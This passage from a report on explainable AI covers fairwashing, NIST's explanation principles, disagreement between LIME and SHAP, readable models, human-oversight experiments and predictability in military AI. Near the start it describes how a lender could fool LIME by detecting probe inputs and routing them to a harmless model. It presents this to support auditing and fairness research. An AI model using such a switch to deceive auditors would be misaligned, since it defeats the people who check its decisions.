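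Companies can also produce misleading explanations on purpose. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack on tools such as LIME, which send the model altered copies of an application. These copies often look unlike any real application, so a dishonest bank could write code to detect them. The code would send real applications to a model that discriminates and the copies to a harmless one, and LIME would then explain the harmless one. In fairwashing, a company builds readable models that approximate its black box but look much fairer. A bank's explanation of its own model is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless somebody else can test the model.

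The Royal Society's most encouraging example is an eye-disease system from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital, which used more than 14,000 retinal scans. The system has two networks. The first turns a scan into a map of features such as haemorrhages, and the second turns the map into a diagnosis with a percentage for its confidence. Doctors can compare the map with the scan before they accept the diagnosis, which is useful because they can catch a haemorrhage that the first network marked by mistake. But both are still deep networks, and the map does not show how the second one weighed the features.

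The reviewers disagreed on whether readable models are less accurate. Hamon and colleagues thought some loss of accuracy seemed almost inevitable when complex models are made easier to interpret, but noted that simple models can be competitive if the data is well prepared. The Royal Society saw little difference in accuracy on some tasks that use structured data. Phillips and colleagues reported both positions, including Rudin's advice to avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless someone can prove that no readable model is as accurate. Under that advice, a bank that used a black box would have to supply the proof, but none of the six reviews adopted this as a rule.

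Technical assessments had barely changed by November 2023, when the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) called post hoc explanations "not a silver bullet" in slides on explainable AI. The slides used a decision tree as an example of a readable model and LIME as an example of a post hoc method.

### NIST's four principles and the refused loan

Phillips and colleagues accept that some AI systems don't need explanations and propose four principles for those that do. The table applies these principles to the applicant the bank refused with a score of 0.35.

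| Principle | What it requires | How the bank could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies some evidence or reason | The letter contains only the word "refused" |
| Meaningful | The intended reader understands the reason | The letter says "feature 12: −0.225" |
| Explanation accuracy | The reason correctly reflects how the system reached its output | The letter blames debt, but the postcode lowered the score |
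| Knowledge limits | The system works only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when confident enough | The bank built the model on salaried staff, and it scores a self-employed applicant anyway |

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a letter with a false reason would satisfy it. The accuracy of an explanation is also separate from the accuracy of the decision, so the bank may be right to refuse the loan but misstate why its model did so.

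Phillips and colleagues illustrate knowledge limits with the example of a program that identifies birds. If someone gives it a picture of an apple, it should answer that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a blurry bird, it should report the bird without naming the species. The equivalent for the self-employed applicant would be no score and a referral to a loan officer.

The demands for meaning and accuracy can conflict, because a complete account of a network would be unreadable and a short one leaves things out. Phillips and colleagues therefore allow the level of detail to vary with the reader. A tornado warning, for example, appropriately tells people to take action without explaining the evidence, because they need to move quickly. But the same flexibility could let a bank omit an awkward factor for the sake of simplicity. Phillips and colleagues also quote a stricter test from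 the researcher Adrian Weller, that an explanation should convey a true understanding "without hiding important details".

NIST, a measurement institute, intended its principles to lead to measurements. To test whether an explanation was meaningful, researchers could ask people to read it and then predict the model's output. To test whether it was accurate, they could delete the parts of an image that the explanation marked as important and see whether the model's answer changed. Phillips and colleagues found little work on measuring knowledge limits and left the subject out of their review of evaluation methods. This is unfortunate for applicants with unusual circumstances, who would benefit most from a system that can detect when it should not answer.

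Phillips and colleagues also judged people by the four principles and found that they did poorly. In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for selections they had never made. Jurors often misunderstood forensic scientists' explanations of evidence. Experts could make accurate judgements without being able to explain how they made them, and putting a judgement into words sometimes made it worse.

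In 2019 the Royal Society answered the argument that it is unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person by pointing out that important human decisions come with second opinions, audits and appeals. Those safeguards exist partly because people explain themselves poorly. If a bank replaces its loan officers with a model and drops the appeals process, applicants lose one of those safeguards.

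### Different readers, different explanations

All the reviews that discuss readers in any detail conclude that no single explanation suits everyone. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. Engineers investigating the failure need a detailed record of every part of the system. The driver only needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, and has no time for anything longer.

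How much the public wants explanations also depends on the setting. In 2018, citizens' juries in Britain considered AI that would diagnose strokes, match kidney donors with patients, shortlist job applicants, and select offenders for rehabilitation. The jurors weighed explanations against the system's accuracy. They put accuracy first in healthcare, but highly valued explanations in criminal justice, where people might need one to challenge the decision.

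The Royal Society concluded that a black box may sometimes be acceptable if tests show it is more accurate than the explainable alternative. The juries' answers only partly support this, because jurors had to treat explanation and accuracy as competing aims, and Rudin disputes that the two must compete. The answers show what people would give up if they had to choose, but not whether a hospital actually has to.

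Hamon and colleagues add that an output can be interpretable to a data scientist and still not count as an explanation in medicine or law. In one of their examples, a university's system refuses a student a scholarship and offers three counterfactuals. According to one of them, the student would have needed a maths score above 11, which the student already has, and a lower class average in physics, which the student can't bring about. A program could generate that statement correctly, but the student would learn nothing useful from it. Hamon and colleagues recommended further work to connect the technical methods with the explanations people expect, and requirements that vary with the level of risk.

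### Weighing an explanation against its cost

Beaudouin and colleagues, a group of nine researchers at Telecom Paris, tried to turn "it depends on the context" into a procedure. Their framework has three steps:

1. Describe the context: who will receive the explanation, how the system operates, how much harm it could do, and what the law requires.
2. Examine the available tools, including post hoc methods and hybrids that combine machine learning with explicit rules.
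3. Choose how much global and local explanation to provide, taking the costs into account.

The UK data protection regulator's guidance, the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, has a similar list of five contextual factors: the domain, the impact on the individual, the data, the urgency and the audience. Cost is not one of the five. Beaudouin and colleagues count seven kinds of cost, which for a lender would be:

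- designing the explanations and building them into the system;
- any accuracy lost by choosing a more explainable model;
- creating and storing records of decisions, which can conflict with the duty to delete personal data;
- disclosing trade secrets;
- helping people to game or attack the system;
- losing freedom in later decisions, because a stated reason becomes a precedent;
- taking longer to bring the product to market.

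"Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability: A Multidisciplinary Approach" (2020) argues that explanations are socially useful "only when total social benefits exceed costs". When a bank explains a loan refusal, it pays most of the costs, while much of the benefit goes to applicants, who can correct a mistake or avoid a second refusal. A bank that counted only its own gains would therefore explain too little. Some of the benefits, such as being able to contest an unfair decision, have no obvious price.

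A stronger objection is that an entitlement to an explanation shouldn't depend on whether the sums work out. Beaudouin and colleagues partly avoid this by making the law one of the contextual factors. In their view, the law often imposes the principle without the details, and the weighing of costs and benefits helps settle the form and level of explanation. That is reasonable for a choice between a one-page letter and a ten-page one. It would be much less reasonable as grounds for sending no letter. (A French bank and a card-payment group helped set up one of the research programmes behind the paper, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is worth knowing when the subject is lenders' costs.)

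Disclosure does more harm through gaming when a model relies on signs that people can change without changing what the signs are supposed to indicate. The Royal Society gives the example of tax inspectors who look for patterns that correlate with evasion. If everyone knew the patterns, evaders would avoid them and go on evading. By contrast, a loan applicant who learns that debt lowered the score and then pays it off has done what the lender wanted.

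Phillips and colleagues warn that an attacker who collects many explanations could piece together how a proprietary model works. ETSI addresses this risk with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Applied to AI, this would mean designing models that remain safe when outsiders understand them. But ETSI concedes that methods to stop people copying such a model were still under development.

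### What ETSI asks developers to write down

ETSI uses "explicability" simply as the British word for explainability, without the ethical meaning that Floridi's committee gave it, and sums it up as "show your working". It wants developers to document the following in language a layperson can understand:

- the system's purpose and the part AI plays in it;
- where each set of data comes from, and how they verified the source;
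- what each set of data is for;
- how they judged its quality, and what they did about bias;
- who is liable for correcting errors and for maintenance.

ETSI gives the example of a garden camera that records whether a cat, dog, fox or badger crossed the lawn at night. A layperson can understand its purpose, see why the developers used pictures of animals, and test it by walking a dog past it. A lending model is harder to test, so the applicant has to rely much more on the documents.

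These documents describe the system before anyone uses it. ETSI also wants a running system to collect evidence about its actions, so that people can later judge whether an action was valid when the system took it. A detailed record of every decision could overload a fast system, so ETSI asks only that the rationale be clear. Making the rationale clear is the hard part for a deep network, and ETSI mostly refers developers to academic research on how to do it.

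Developers should also state how accurate the system is and how they measured it. ETSI suggests two measures:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives}+\text{false positives}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives}+\text{false negatives}}$$

Suppose a picture contains twelve dogs and ten cats. The system labels eight animals as dogs, but only five of them are. Its precision is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its recall is 5/12, or about 42%. An applicant who knew the equivalent figures for a lending model could judge how often it makes mistakes. The figures would not show whether the reason in the bank's letter was the real one, because they measure the accuracy of decisions, not explanations.

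### Who should check the explanation

Hamon and colleagues treat explanation as part of safety because engineers who understand how a system works can more easily find the conditions in which it fails. Deep networks can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, a change to an image that people can barely see may stop a classifier from recognising a school bus. Hamon and colleagues overstate the case, however, when they claim that a sound explanation "guarantees" that the patterns a model has learned are causal and not accidental. LIME's explanation of the Atheism classifier was useful because it exposed an accidental pattern. An explanation can accurately describe a bad model, so someone has to examine the explanation and judge whether the pattern makes sense.

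Their report also describes a fatal crash that could be explained largely from records. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators' records show that the system classed her alternately as a vehicle and an unknown object, then as a bicycle 2.5 seconds before impact, and placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. The investigators also found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. They could identify that flaw without explaining the network's individual weights, which supports ETSI's emphasis on documents and logs.

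For certification, Hamon and colleagues propose an impact assessment, modelled on those the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data, followed by extensive tests on outside data and unusual cases. Third parties could audit the algorithms, and the audits might develop into certificates. A certificate might need an expiry date, because a model that keeps learning can behave very differently after a few updates. Hamon and colleagues want a person to make the final decision in critical uses where no safe technical solution exists.

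Koene and colleagues had recommended that public institutions do much of this work. Their options included impact assessments for public-sector algorithms, a regulator that could investigate suspected rights violations, support for watchdogs and whistleblowers, and international coordination.

| Review | Can anyone explain a deep network? | For whom? | Who should check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koene and colleagues | Partly, but the focus is on accountability | The public and oversight bodies | Regulators, public bodies, watchdogs |
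| Royal Society | In part, with a risk of misleading accounts | Developers, regulators and people affected, each separately | Auditors and appeal bodies |
| Hamon and colleagues | Not generally to the point of understanding it | Users, engineers and certifiers | The operator, and possibly outside auditors |
| Phillips and colleagues | In part, by methods that people can manipulate | Whoever the explanation is meant for | Researchers and auditors, with measures still under development |
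| ETSI | In part, through academic methods | Laypeople | Third parties, including official assessors for high-risk systems |
| EDPS | In part; post hoc methods are no complete solution | People affected by decisions | People, with the help of questions about transparency |

Most of these proposals are about checking the system. Phillips and colleagues most clearly treat the accuracy of the explanation as a separate matter, but they name no authority to test it and set no passing score. An auditor who only reads the bank's explanations could miss both the switch between two models and the fairwashing, and would be much more likely to find them by inspecting the code and running the model on chosen applications. The reviews give good reasons for that kind of access, though trade secrecy remains an obstacle in nearly all of them.

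### What has happened to the reviews since

The Royal Society has archived its web page for the briefing, with a notice that the content may no longer reflect its position. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023), from the Joint Research Centre, applied the work to a single industry. The standards that Hamon and colleagues wanted have been slow to arrive. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still listed a European standard on accuracy and robustness as under development while amendments to the AI Act were pending.

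Phillips and colleagues had noted the need for a framework to manage AI risks, and NIST released one in 2023 that includes explainability among several properties of trustworthy AI. ETSI followed its report with a technical specification on the same subject, TS 104 224, in 2025. The European Parliament's study remains a set of options proposed by its authors, although the EU has since passed a law that covers some of the same topics.

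The reviews deal mainly with models that assign a score or a label. Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, no system could yet hold a two-way conversation about its own output, in which a person asks follow-up questions and the machine asks for clarification. Chatbots based on large language models now do this routinely. An explanation can be much easier to understand in conversation and still be inaccurate.

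## Experiments on whether explanations are accurate and useful

The technical reviews warned that an explanation could be wrong about the model it describes. Measuring how often this happens is difficult because nobody knows the true reason for a deep network's output. Most experiments on accuracy therefore look for signs that an explanation is unreliable, such as when it changes even though the application and the score have barely changed. Usefulness is easier to test, at least in principle. Researchers give people different amounts of explanation and see who makes better decisions.

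### Small changes in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, start from the premise that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Their measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and takes the worst case among an input's close neighbours:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

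Here *e(x)* is the list of contributions that a method such as SHAP assigns to the input *x*. The applicant with the score of 0.35 had contributions of +0.075 for income and −0.225 for debt. Suppose a second applicant, whose application is only 0.05 away on a common scale, also scores 0.35 but gets −0.100 for income and −0.050 for debt. Each contribution differs by 0.175, so the two explanations are about 0.25 apart, five times the distance between the applications. In their letters, the first applicant would read that debt lowered the score, and the second that it was mainly income.

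In the experiments, LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a simple linear classifier, but those of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. The researchers also altered a photograph of a dog in a way people could hardly see. The classifier labelled it a bull mastiff both times, with a probability of 0.7308 before and 0.7307 after, but the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the output, looked remarkably different. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper, found a similar pattern in a different set of small images, where a little noise lowered the classifier's accuracy only mildly but made the explanations much less alike.

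Most of the 2018 figures come from a deliberate search for the worst neighbour, so they don't show how likely this is to happen to an ordinary applicant. *ExSum* (2022) also challenges the premise, pointing out that a correct explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. If a decision tree splits at 3, it sends the values 2.99 and 3.01 down different branches, and the true reasons for the two results may have nothing in common. This can happen even when the score is unchanged, because a model can reach the same number in two different ways.

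Instability is a reason to distrust an explanation, but not proof that it is wrong. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that an engineer tracing a fault may want to see every quirk of the model, while someone trying to understand a decision needs the factors that matter consistently for similar cases. One remedy is to train a network to produce stable explanations as part of its own calculation. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) reports that such a network's explanations were substantially more stable than those from the post hoc methods it tested.

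### Different methods, different reasons

LIME and SHAP may give a bank different explanations for the same loan refusal. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often run into such disagreements. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial and another in which it counted against it.

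The interviews gave the researchers their definition of disagreement. Data scientists mostly look at which features come top, in what order and with what sign, so the measures count matches on each. The simplest is

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{\text{number of features in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

If LIME's top three features are debt, income and postcode, and SHAP's are debt, postcode and age, the lists share two of three, so the agreement is 2/3. Only debt holds the same position in both, so rank agreement, a stricter measure, is 1/3.

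Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly.

| Data | What they found |
|---|---|
| COMPAS records, 7 features | For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants |
| German loan applicants, 20 features | Generally stronger disagreement than on COMPAS |
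| News sentences | Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words |
| Photographs | LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered (correlation 0.90), while two gradient methods had almost no correlation on single pixels (0.001) |

Disagreement for a neural network tended to be similar to, or stronger than, disagreement for logistic regression, a much simpler model. This is a problem because people most need the software for complex models.

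In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers on how they settle such conflicts, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The samples are small, but it is hard to see what principled rule they could have used, because the methods measure different things. LIME estimates how the score responds to small changes in this applicant's data, whereas SHAP compares the applicant with an average one. Both can be right, and the applicant can rarely tell from the letter which comparison was made.

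This finding still holds because the methods measure different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more about it. That would reduce some of the bank's confusion, but two methods that agree can still both misrepresent how the model reaches its decisions.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

For an engineer looking for a bug, conflicting explanations are a nuisance. For a bank that expects a complaint they can be an opportunity. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, separate cooperative settings, where everyone wants the best explanation, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. A refused loan is their standard example of an adversarial setting. The bank would like a reason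 that nobody can contest, and it has at least four ways to influence which reason comes out:

- the explanation method;
- the method's settings, such as how wide a neighbourhood LIME uses;
- the model itself, where several are about equally accurate;
- the group of people with whom SHAP compares the applicant.

An institution can choose an explanation that suits it without committing fraud. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, yet SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently for each model. On the German loan data, an ordinary black-box model yielded more than 100 possible counterfactual explanations per person, all of which could be true. The bank could cite an applicant's debt, which the applicant can't dispute, and leave out a counterfactual that pointed to something more embarrassing.

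Bordt and colleagues also doubt that an inspector could catch this by examining explanations. To check whether an explanation matches the model, the inspector must be able to run the model on chosen cases. An inspector with that access can test directly whether the bank treats men and women differently, and doesn't need the bank's explanations.

This argument is strong on discrimination but weaker as a general case against explaining refusals, because an applicant can't learn from an inspector's test of the whole system that the debt figure in their file belongs to someone else. They might learn it from a counterfactual. Bordt and colleagues also say that post hoc methods remain useful for debugging and research. They recommend readable models where a single true reason is essential, though they knew of no research that had tested those models when the bank using them had something to hide.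 A bank that publishes its decision tree can't pick a convenient reason for each refusal, but it still chooses which tree to use.

### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Replacing black boxes with readable models is attractive only if the readable models make decisions about as well. Rudin argues that they usually do on data with meaningful variables. Her main example is a short list of rules that matched the performance of COMPAS, the risk tool used in US courts.

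The 130 or more factors in COMPAS bring their own errors. Staff type the answers in, and if they get 1% of them wrong, the chance that a form contains at least one mistake is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 73\%$$

With three factors it would be about 3%. Typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to weigh that alongside the score themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. Anyone could see the omission in a readable model.

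Another of Rudin's examples is a points system, built by an algorithm, for predicting arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for being 18 to 24 and one for having at least two prior arrests, and loses a point for being 40 or over. Further points depend on other details of the arrest record. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no further points scores 2, a predicted risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a predicted risk of 26.9%. A judge can check the score by hand and dispute how it is calculated, for example whether youth should count so heavily.

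Post hoc explanations of COMPAS have already caused trouble. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks the conclusion didn't follow, since COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Its results may still be unfair, but the public argued about a substitute for the model because the real one was secret.

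In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black-box model to predict loan default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead entered a readable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

Rudin explains such results by arguing that a limited dataset often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, known as a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a conjecture. Even if such a model exists, finding it can be a very hard computing problem, and many organisations have nobody trained to do it.

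The best reply to Rudin starts from that drawback and adds that loans and bail are examples that favour her argument. Krishna and colleagues take the more common view that complex models such as deep networks are often more accurate. How far that is true depends on the type of data.

For data in tables, the evidence still favours Rudin, at least against deep networks. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues chose a random forest over a deep network for the lending experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, partly because research from 2022 had found that tree-based models still do better on typical tables. But a random forest can contain hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to read at once. Such results show that a bank may not need deep learning, but leave open how much accuracy it would lose by using a single short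 tree.

Deep learning has a clear lead on images. Rudin's answer is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. It identifies a sparrow, for example, because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes researchers derived them from, but they are only partly readable. A person can see which two heads the network matched, but not why its learned measure of similarity treats them as alike.

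The case for readable models is weakest for text, because the strongest systems are large language models with billions of weights, and no short list of rules can do what they do.

The trade-off between accuracy and readability is therefore real for some tasks and small or absent for others. This makes Rudin's milder policy proposal more useful than a ban on black boxes that a readable model could match. Under the milder proposal, an organisation that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. A lender, for example, would have to test readable models on its own data, and a supervisor could see whether using one would reduce accuracy by two percentage points or not at all.

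Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) made a similar argument to policymakers in *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They complain that policies demand "explainability" without distinguishing between models that are readable from the start and models that are explained afterwards. They want policy to make that distinction, especially in high-risk uses, and to judge an explanation by whether people can understand it and whether it describes the model completely and correctly.

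The distinction is a good one, and the experiments on stability and disagreement support it. But all three authors work for PolyML, a company developing its own machine-learning technology, and an appendix presents a new technique for building explainable models. The paper also excludes generative AI, so it offers little help with the systems for which readable alternatives are hardest to find.

### DARPA's four-year programme

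The US defence research agency, DARPA, made the largest early attempt to find out how explanations affect their users. It planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes three parts of the work: building models that are easier to explain, designing the screens and dialogues that present the explanations, and studying the psychology of effective explanations.

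*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), written by the programme's manager, lists the questions a user should be able to answer, including why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it fails and how to correct an error. These are harder than the question SHAP answers. A list of contributions shows the applicant part of why the model made its decision, but not when the model tends to fail.

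DARPA assumed at the outset that explainable models would be less accurate. Its call for proposals included a chart showing accuracy falling as explainability rose. Rudin objects that the chart had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) is one team's unusually frank account of its work on agents that learn by trial and error. Many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle, and the team concluded that they were poorly suited to explanation. This makes sense, because an agent that fails when its surroundings change slightly may have no general strategy to describe. The team also found that explanations had to fit the situation closely, and that people formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI worked and were hard to talk out of them.

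That last result matters because the programme's goal was for users to trust systems *appropriately*. Users benefit from an explanation if it leads them to trust a good system more and a bad one less, but not if they trust both more, however satisfied they say they are with it. According to the title of a study cited in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI validate their explanations with humans.

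### A trial with 8,860 people and a loan refusal

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published one of the largest such tests, *Credit where credit is due*, in February 2025. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 adults online and asked each to judge five algorithm-assisted credit decisions as if they were the applicant. Two of the decisions were correct and three were wrong. Participants could accept or challenge each one, and earned money for right answers.

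The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four explanations. The control group saw a list of the data available to the algorithm. Another group saw only the features that had mattered, and a third saw parts of both. The last group also saw the exact rule the algorithm had applied, which came from a simple decision tree.

| | List of data | Important features | Both | Both, plus the exact rule |
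|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all five decisions | 82% | −3 points | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data in the file | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted that one factor had outweighed everything else | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted that the algorithm had ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were worse at judging its decisions, yet more confident in their judgments. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant with an income of £180,000 because of debt-collection accounts, without taking income into account. In the control group, which saw only the list of data, 77% challenged the refusal, compared with 59% of those who could read the rule. The control group accepted correct decisions just as often as the others, so it was not simply more suspicious.

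Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing the rule encouraged people to check whether the algorithm had followed it, when they should have asked whether the rule made sense. They call this speculative, but it fits the results well. Seeing the rule gave people no advantage in spotting wrong data, and it did the most damage where the rule itself was at fault.

The tree in the trial was about as readable as a model gets, yet showing it to people made them worse at finding its faults. This counts against expecting readable models to help applicants directly. It matters less for Rudin's main argument, which concerns what experts, judges and analysts can find when they can inspect the model. A lender's own checkers might have noticed at once that the tree ignored income.

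Every group in the trial received some explanation, so the trial didn't test whether explaining is better than saying nothing. The applicants were imaginary, and a decision counted as wrong if it differed from the researchers' own prediction of who would fall behind on payments. Real applicants know their own finances and have more reason to dispute a decision. Still, over 90% of participants in every group said the explanation was helpful, and the gap between their confidence and their performance is a good reason to distrust surveys in which customers say the same.

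### Following the machine when it is wrong

Overreliance means accepting an AI's recommendation when it is wrong. Explanations can increase overreliance by making a bad recommendation more persuasive, though they might also reduce it by exposing bad reasons. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports an experiment in which evaluators screened innovative ideas with AI advice. When the advice came with a written narrative, evaluators were disproportionately likely to follow recommendations to reject, and so rejected more ideas that an independent expert panel would have kept.

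Practice doesn't necessarily help people use explanations well. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people received an explanation of how an algorithm worked and used it over several rounds, but didn't learn to disregard its poor recommendations. It also gives examples of successful oversight, including child welfare workers who corrected bad algorithmic advice and drivers who took over from a self-driving car in danger.

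Other experiments suggest the opposite, including a 2023 study listed in *Engaging with AI* (2025), *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites research which found that "cognitive forcing" can also reduce overreliance. This approach makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by asking for their own judgement first. Explanations therefore don't always make people rely too much on AI. The effect depends on the task, the form of the explanation and whether people have a reason to read it carefully.

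In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers, using an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it, even though its recommendation was the profitable one. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations looked purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that people preferred not to know about the discrimination they were profiting from.

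In a further experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when these would have improved their decisions. A bank that gives its loan officers access to explanations can't assume they will look at them.

### Professionals overseeing a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight with professionals who make such decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained models on the results to predict who would do well at the sums or repay the loan. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out.

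In 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. An explanation based on LIME showed how each characteristic had affected the applicant's grade, so a user of the generic model could see two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". The researchers also told these users that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

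Despite the warning and the explanation, professionals were overall no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. Those who chose without a model slightly favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender preference, and those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also made professionals less likely to choose Italian applicants.

Even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more with its help than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms. The model's modest influence was still enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias.

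Everyone who had a model also saw explanations, so the experiment can't isolate the explanations' effect. It does show that a bias can persist even when an explanation reveals it, which seems to conflict with Chan's finding that people overrule a model once they see whom it penalises. Pay may explain some of the difference. The European professionals' pay depended on how their chosen applicants performed, and Chan's participants lost interest in explanations under similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on how their decisions turned out, neither of which LIME can provide.

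The Joint Research Centre's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that individual oversight is insufficient and calls for monitoring of outcomes, training and clear rules on overriding. Walter (2023), in a brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, argues that organisations should test human oversight before anyone relies on it, and use another safeguard if it fails to prevent harm or makes matters worse. A lender could run a simple test by giving loan officers some deliberately wrong refusals, with their explanations, and counting how many they catch.

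## Explaining military AI, 2020 to 2026

The loan officers and recruiters in those experiments could look at an explanation before they decided, but soldiers often have less time. Many states define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. At that point there may be no human decision left for an explanation to inform. AI laws such as the EU's generally exempt defence, so the main international work on explaining these weapons comes from disarmament researchers, the Red Cross and a commission that the Netherlands set up.

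### Predictability and understandability

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute within the UN, and governments don't have to follow its advice. In September 2020, while government experts were meeting in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, it published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of the black-box problem. In it, Holland Michel (2020) asked what it means for military AI to be predictable and understandable, how much of each a weapon needs, and how to make sure of it. Both terms were already common in the debate, but *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's announcement of the study, said there was "significant ambiguity" about their meaning.

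A system is predictable if people can foresee what it will do, and understandable if they can tell why it does it. Understandability roughly covers explainability and interpretability.

Anyone can understand how a footstep sets off a landmine, but the soldier who lays it can't predict who will step on it, or when. The reverse can be true of a deep network that recognises tanks. If it has labelled thousands of test images correctly, its operators can predict its answers on similar images without knowing which features it uses. They can't be nearly as confident about images that look different, because they don't know which differences affect its answers.

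Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, summarised this study and the institute's other research. They stress that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable, since both depend partly on who is using the system and where. Several things make a weapon harder to foresee or understand:

- complex surroundings that change quickly, as they do in war;
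- differences between the data used in development and the data the weapon meets in the field;
- hidden interactions among its parts, or with other autonomous systems in a swarm, which can create feedback loops;
- machine learning that continues after the tests, so that the results may no longer hold.

Limits on a weapon's task, location and surroundings make its behaviour easier to foresee, and training helps its users understand it. But technical safeguards can backfire. For example, a backup system adds complexity and may make operators less watchful.

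### What UNIDIR suggested to states

Holland Michel's study covers technical approaches to explaining AI and gives states and militaries five options, which *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI* lists:

1. Agree on common terms for predictability and understandability.
2. Learn from civilian work on both.
3. Study what determines the appropriate level of each.
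4. Develop standard metrics to grade them.
5. Find out whether training and testing can give people a robust understanding of a system and prepare them for its unpredictability.

Civilian industry has useful precedents. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the UN talks in 2019 that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for predictability, reliability and human supervision (ICRC, 2019).

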